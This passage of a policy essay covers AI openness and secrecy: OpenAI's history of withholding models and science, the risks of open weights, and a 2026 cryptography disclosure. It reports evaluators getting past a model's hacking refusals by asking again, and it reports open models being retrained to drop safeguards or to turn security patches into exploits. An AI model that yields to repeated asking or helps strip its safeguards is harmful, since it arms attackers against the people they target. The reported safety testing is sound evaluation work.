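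Open weights add to the danger because their release is permanent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies that other people run, and those people can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of American models.

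Epoch AI reported a more concrete case in October 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes in its source code before the corrected version reaches users. Researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, which turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. In this case publication did let anyone with modest means build an attack, because the fix revealed the flaw. But this was a test, and such tests don't measure how often criminals succeed or how much harm they would have done anyway with other tools. The best open models also remain less capable than the newest closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below them.

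This evidence is about releasing model weights, while Sutskever wrote about sharing science. Someone who downloads a dangerous model can use it that day, but someone who reads a paper still has to build one. The measured risks are therefore a stronger reason to withhold the weights of dangerous models than to withhold research.

### Knowing when to stop

Alexander ended his essay hoping that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Two weeks later Sutskever recommended sharing less as AI came nearer, but did not describe such a process.

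The possibility of a hard takeoff makes such a process more important and harder to design. If AI can go from a cow's intelligence to superhuman ability in a month, its developers have to stop publishing while it still seems harmless. People who work on AI can misjudge its pace. In August 2026 Anthropic doubted that the techniques behind Claude's partial result would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It may have been right about those techniques, but a proof came that autumn anyway. Anthropic had itself suggested that Claude, "like many of us, underestimates the rate of AI progress".

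Developers can allow for such forecasting mistakes by stopping publication early. Bostrom thought openness had little downside while advanced AI was far off, because other researchers would have learned or rediscovered the published ideas by the time they mattered. Suppose rediscovery takes two years. A developer should then stop publishing at least two years before it expects dangerous AI. An approximate forecast is enough if it errs on the side of stopping too soon, because the developer can still publish withheld results later but can't undo publication.

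This is close to Sutskever's plan, and Bostrom also recognized that early openness helps a laboratory recruit. But he saw a drawback that Sutskever did not mention. People favor openness partly because it might prevent one group from monopolizing AI, and a laboratory that can close whenever it likes offers no such protection. A reversible policy, he wrote, "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Sutskever promised that everyone would benefit from the fruits of AI, so if OpenAI was going to stop publishing, people would need some other reason to believe him, such as a legal duty.

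### Scrutiny, defence and concentrated power

Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He pointed to Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software really did. He wanted large, secret AI projects to provoke the same public outrage, so that the best researchers would refuse to join them and governments would shut them down. He thought such projects would be hard to hide because they needed so much computing power. He also praised DeepMind for open-sourcing its work. Ten weeks earlier, DeepMind's head had privately warned Musk against that approach.

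Hibbard's question applies to every developer that withholds research for safety. The laboratory decides what is dangerous, often profits from secrecy, and holds the information outsiders would need to check its decision. Bostrom observed that most groups will probably think of themselves as unusually altruistic and careful, whether or not they are. But Hibbard's remedy depends on detecting reckless projects in time and on every relevant government being willing to stop them.

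Openness also helps people defend themselves. Organizations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them and rely on them without fear that the supplier will withdraw them, and some safety research requires access to the weights. The software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defense during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His reply is more convincing for hospitals than for Hugging Face, which has the engineers to respond quickly.

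The largest objection to secrecy is that it could concentrate power. Altman and Musk had told Levy that many AIs in many hands would be safer than one AI far stronger than the rest. Alexander doubted that monopoly was such a serious threat. He noted that Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and that governments could regulate or break up a company that grew too strong. If AI advanced too fast for governments to respond, he argued, giving everyone the research would be even more dangerous. He thought even a world run by Google would be a far smaller disaster than human extinction.

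Hibbard expected the owners of advanced AI to be harder to restrain than Microsoft. More intelligence would bring more money, which would buy more intelligence, and a few systems would pull ahead. Their owners could use conversation to influence what people buy and how they vote, and could capture the regulators, since few outsiders would understand the technology. If Hibbard is right, Alexander can't count on governments to break up the monopoly.

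Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI, but he doubted that it spreads power evenly. When everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most computers, which favors existing governments and large companies. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group might find that idea and monopolize the benefits. He also questioned whether many AIs would keep each other in check. Developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw, and if there are many independent powers, just one might be enough to release a weapon that nobody can defend against.

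Bostrom's view of openness depended partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the population dies each year, so people alive today have a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon and widely shared, and openness might help with both. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction, and he thought this favored a less competitive race.

Alexander's comparison with extinction is persuasive only if secrecy makes extinction noticeably less likely. The measured lags suggest that withholding both research and weights gains months, and competing companies may not use that time for safety work. Withholding them also gives a company power over everyone else, whether or not a hard takeoff happens.

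### Opening some things and closing others

Bostrom and Krakovna both favored a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Bostrom thought developers should share their safety methods and be open about their goals and how they govern themselves, but keep the science and code behind advanced systems private when the race is close. Rivals who know a developer's goals, and expect to gain something if it wins, have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He was less sure about revealing how capable a system is. Governments and the public could prepare better, but competitors who learned how close the race was might speed up.

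Krakovna drew a finer distinction between the code for an AI's objective, meaning what the system is built to pursue, and the code that makes it good at pursuing it. A developer could publish only the first, and outsiders could then judge whether the objective reflected society's values. This is harder with today's language models because their basic training objective, predicting text, reveals little about how the finished model will behave. Developers can still publish the rules they train a model to follow and the tests they run on it, but outsiders need access to the model to check that the rules work.

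She also warned that it is hard to verify how much a company is sharing, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. She proposed that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines for what each should publish. Sutskever drew none of these distinctions in his email. He wrote that it was fine not to share "the science", a term that also covers methods for keeping AI under control.

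## What OpenAI withheld and who has benefited

In his email, Sutskever said that OpenAI could keep its science private and that everyone should benefit from AI. OpenAI has withheld much more since 2019. At first it cited only the risk of misuse, but it later added commercial reasons, which Sutskever described in 2023 as the main ones. How widely it has shared the benefits depends on whether "benefits" means using AI, owning part of the business or having a say in decisions.

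| Decision | What OpenAI shared | What it withheld | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, small version of the model | Full model's weights (until November), training code, dataset | Misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Detailed paper, access through an interface | Weights | Revenue, running costs, misuse |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results, paid access | Weights, size, data, computing power, training method | Competition and safety |
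| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Weights | Training data, details of the method | For releasing the weights: to reach more people |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | The fact that they exist | Methods, exact dates of discovery | Security |

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Sutskever and six co-authors announced GPT-2 in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 wrote fluent text, and they withheld the finished model because they feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. They quoted the Charter's warning that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, and said their decision might reflect "the early beginnings of such concerns". They were worried about misuse of a fairly weak model, which has little to do with a hard takeoff. They also published the method in a paper, so they held back the model more than the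 science.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the May version about a quarter. OpenAI gave selected research partners access to larger versions. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full weights in November, so it had exclusive possession of the model for much less than the nine-month delay. The lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

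In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models behind the API. Selling access would help pay for research. The models were so expensive to run that few organizations except larger companies could have benefited from them. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API, but could not take back a model it had released.

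The argument about cost comes closest to Sutskever's definition, because it implies that a closed product can benefit more people than an open model. But the argument was only partly convincing, since a company with enough hardware could have run an open GPT-3 for everyone else, as hosting companies now do with open-weight models. Three months later, OpenAI also gave Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, more than ordinary access. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI's own announcement (2020) left out "exclusively" and assured API customers that nothing would change for them.

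OpenAI (2024) later described this decision to the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy and was studying open weights. OpenAI quoted its reasons about revenue and misuse but left out the one about larger companies.

### GPT-4 and Sutskever's defense of secrecy

OpenAI withheld the science behind GPT-4 as well as the weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has pages of exam results and a long discussion of risks, but almost no information about how OpenAI built the model. For example, OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but did not give enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. It attributed the secrecy to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

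Sutskever publicly explained the decision three times in six weeks, each time saying that competition mattered more than safety. He told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment". He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". At Stanford in April, an interviewer asked whether safety or the need for money from Microsoft and others had driven the change. Sutskever answered that current capability was "still not that high" and that AI was in a "competitive phase". Each time, he also predicted that safety would become an important reason for secrecy as models grew stronger.

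Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) has Sutskever's fullest account of when to close. He acknowledged that open source helps prevent a concentration of power among the people who build AI, and called it "a great thing" while capability is low, but said it would become "obviously irresponsible" at some higher level. His example of a model above that level was one that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, renting the space, hiring technicians and running the experiments. GPT-4 seems to have been weak enough to open-source by this test, but OpenAI kept it closed. He could have argued from Bostrom's analysis that an AI company should stop publishing well before its models become dangerous, but he did not defend GPT-4's secrecy that way.

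Sutskever had not mentioned competition as a reason for secrecy in the 2016 email. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He added that open-sourcing makes no sense if AGI will be extremely powerful, so he may have meant only that OpenAI should never have suggested it would open-source AGI. Even so, his answer fits poorly with OpenAI's claim a year later that everyone had understood from the start that it planned to change its approach.

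Critics thought the secrecy could make AI less safe. Ben Schmidt, of the software company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what data went into a model to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never practiced in snow. Sutskever conceded that outside study of models would be good, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some research institutions access. He treated the training data as technology that OpenAI should guard like the rest of the design. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data, a legal risk that secrecy can hide.

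In its March 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky", and that a study of GPT-4's usefulness for creating biological threats had found no significant added risk. But it also reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such misuse is a good safety reason to withhold weights, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also hid GPT-4's size and the amount of computing power it used.

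The competitive and safety motives overlap, however, because slowing competitors protects revenue and can also give the leader more time for safety work. Sutskever's interviews are useful evidence because he distinguished the two motives and said which mattered more.

### Sutskever after OpenAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the following month. He wanted to build advanced AI away from market pressure, and the company planned no product before it had a safe superintelligence. This plan is a stricter version of the 2016 email, because the public would get neither the science nor early products and would benefit only once the AI existed.

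Sutskever partly changed his mind about early products. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He argued that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine and will take it seriously only when they can see it. His company had not yet released a model. He remained guarded about the science, and declined to explain one of his ideas about machine learning because researchers no longer discuss all such ideas freely.

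### Open weights again, and current policy

By early 2025 OpenAI had a competitive reason to release model weights. That January Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing, as Fortune (2025) reported. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told the magazine that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the company's API.

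OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two open-weight language models on 5 August, the company's first since GPT-2. Their Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell them. Altman described them to Fortune (2025) as a way to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". OpenAI trained them with techniques informed by its best internal systems, but did not publish the training data or the details of the method. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

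OpenAI also tested the danger of release more directly with gpt-oss than it had with GPT-2. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker would, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and compared it with other models. The retrained version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not greatly increase what attackers could already do. The test addresses the main danger of open weights, that other people can remove the safeguards, but it can't cover methods that attackers invent later.

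Later in 2025, OpenAI released versions of gpt-oss that sort content by safety rules developers write themselves (Neowin, *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*). OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes no further open-weight models.

OpenAI set out its general policy in the NTIA comment, where it called open weights and API access two tools for "achieving beneficial AI". It promised to assess a model's dangers before either kind of release. It also said it would not deploy a model that posed a "High" or "Critical" risk, or train a "Critical" one, unless safeguards could reduce the risk to "Medium".

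OpenAI has since revised those rules, and its models have become much more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI introduced it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. Sutskever said in 2023 that safety would later become a reason to withhold models, and that reason now clearly applies to the weights of a model like Astra. OpenAI also still has commercial reasons to withhold them.

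### The cryptography statement

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so programmers can't fix them just by correcting a coding error. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards, intended to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

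They reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to the policy in Sutskever's email. The companies kept dangerous science private and gave the public a warning it could act on. Competition is an unlikely motive, because two rivals made the announcement together and neither is selling the result. Anthropic had also published similar work when the danger was lower. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected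 systems in use.

The secrecy may not last long. If two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, a third laboratory could too, and it now knows there is something to look for. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their plan depends on everyone replacing the vulnerable cryptography before others find the weaknesses.

The case also differs from the email because Sutskever was writing about the science of building AI, while the companies withheld findings that AI produced. Delaying publication makes sense because the methods will become less dangerous once people have replaced the old cryptography, though the companies did not promise to publish them then. OpenAI's reason for keeping a model's training method secret has no similar end point.

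OpenAI's staff had worried for years that AI might break encryption. Josh Achiam, now its chief futurist, testified at the trial that in 2018 they did not know whether someone might leave an AI running overnight and find in the morning that it could "crack encryption and take over the world". AI has now found weaknesses in encryption, but it has not suddenly taken over the world, and the companies had time to warn the government.

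### Who can use the models

OpenAI's strongest evidence that people in general have benefited is the number who use ChatGPT. In its recap of its September 2026 developer conference, it reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. It has also extended free use. In July it offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models, and in August it announced on its home page that free users would get wider access to GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the generation before GPT-6. On 7 October it began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide, according to its release list.

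When OpenAI published Sutskever's email in 2024, it argued that building "widely-available beneficial tools" advances its mission. It gave examples of people who benefited without paying for a subscription themselves. Digital Green, which advises farmers in Kenya and India, had used OpenAI's models to cut the cost of its advice a hundredfold. A hospital group in Rhode Island had used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms so that a child of about 12 could read them. OpenAI chose these examples, but the benefits are real, and people received them without needing access to OpenAI's training methods.

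The objection is that OpenAI decides who gets this access and on what terms. At launch, it sold GPT-4 to ChatGPT subscribers and business customers. It approved each GPT-3 customer's uses individually and told customers it would end access for harmful uses. OpenAI presented this control as an advantage over open source, "where access cannot be adjusted". The same control that lets OpenAI stop a spammer also lets it raise prices, limit free use or drop a whole country, unless a law or contract restricts what it may do.

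The gpt-oss models are a partial answer, because OpenAI can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, but they don't guarantee access to its best models. The public also can't use the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, so for now the strongest AI is available mainly to the companies that built it. They may have good safety reasons for that, but it means not everyone can benefit from the best AI that exists.

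### Who owns the gains

OpenAI began with donations, including $38 million from Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* put its value at $852 billion in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, had roughly $200 billion in assets. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, the Foundation owns a little under a quarter of the company.

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it reported that the Foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. Later investment would have reduced those percentages. If it diluted Microsoft and the Foundation equally, Microsoft's stake would also be worth a little over $200 billion at the 2026 valuation.

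Some founders and employees became very rich. According to trial testimony, Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion, and Achiam said his was worth more than $50 million. Musk's lawyer cited a passage from Brockman's journal about possibly gaining up to $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. People outside the company who own no shares, directly or through an investor, have a financial claim only in the loose sense that the Foundation is supposed to spend its money for humanity.

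Altman argues that the business created far more for charity than donations could have. When Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford had raised over $3 billion in a year, Altman answered that he could not have got well over $200 billion into a non-profit any other way. His argument is persuasive about the size of the Foundation, but its shares benefit the public only when it sells them or spends the income. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, about an eighth of Eddy's valuation, to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The whole $200 billion would come to about $24 for each person alive.

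The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor secrecy, because its OpenAI shares are worth more if competitors can't copy the company's models. Secrecy therefore helps pay for the benefits the Foundation is supposed to share. Sutskever's definition permits this, since he asked only that everyone benefit. Someone who believed Musk's version of the founding promise would see it as a conflict of interest.

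### Who decides

Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep AGI out of the control of any one person, "no matter how good their intents are". OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the non-profit still controls the company and that two state attorneys general oversee it. Altman also testified that Microsoft may commercialize AGI only as far as OpenAI itself does. If OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, Microsoft could not sell it either.

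These rules limit what a large investor can do, but they leave the main decisions to a small board. The board's formal power has also proved fragile, since Altman was back in charge within days after it removed him in 2023. ChatGPT users have no vote on what OpenAI builds, publishes or withdraws.

When OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that the company had good reasons to do so, but that individual companies should not make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to examine a model's risks and help decide whether to release it.

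The US government has since taken on part of that role. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was the first leading American model to go through a government access process before its public release. The process gave someone outside OpenAI a say over one of the company's most important decisions. But the reviewer was the Trump administration, which has its own interests in military and economic power, so the process falls short of the independent scrutiny Whittlestone proposed.
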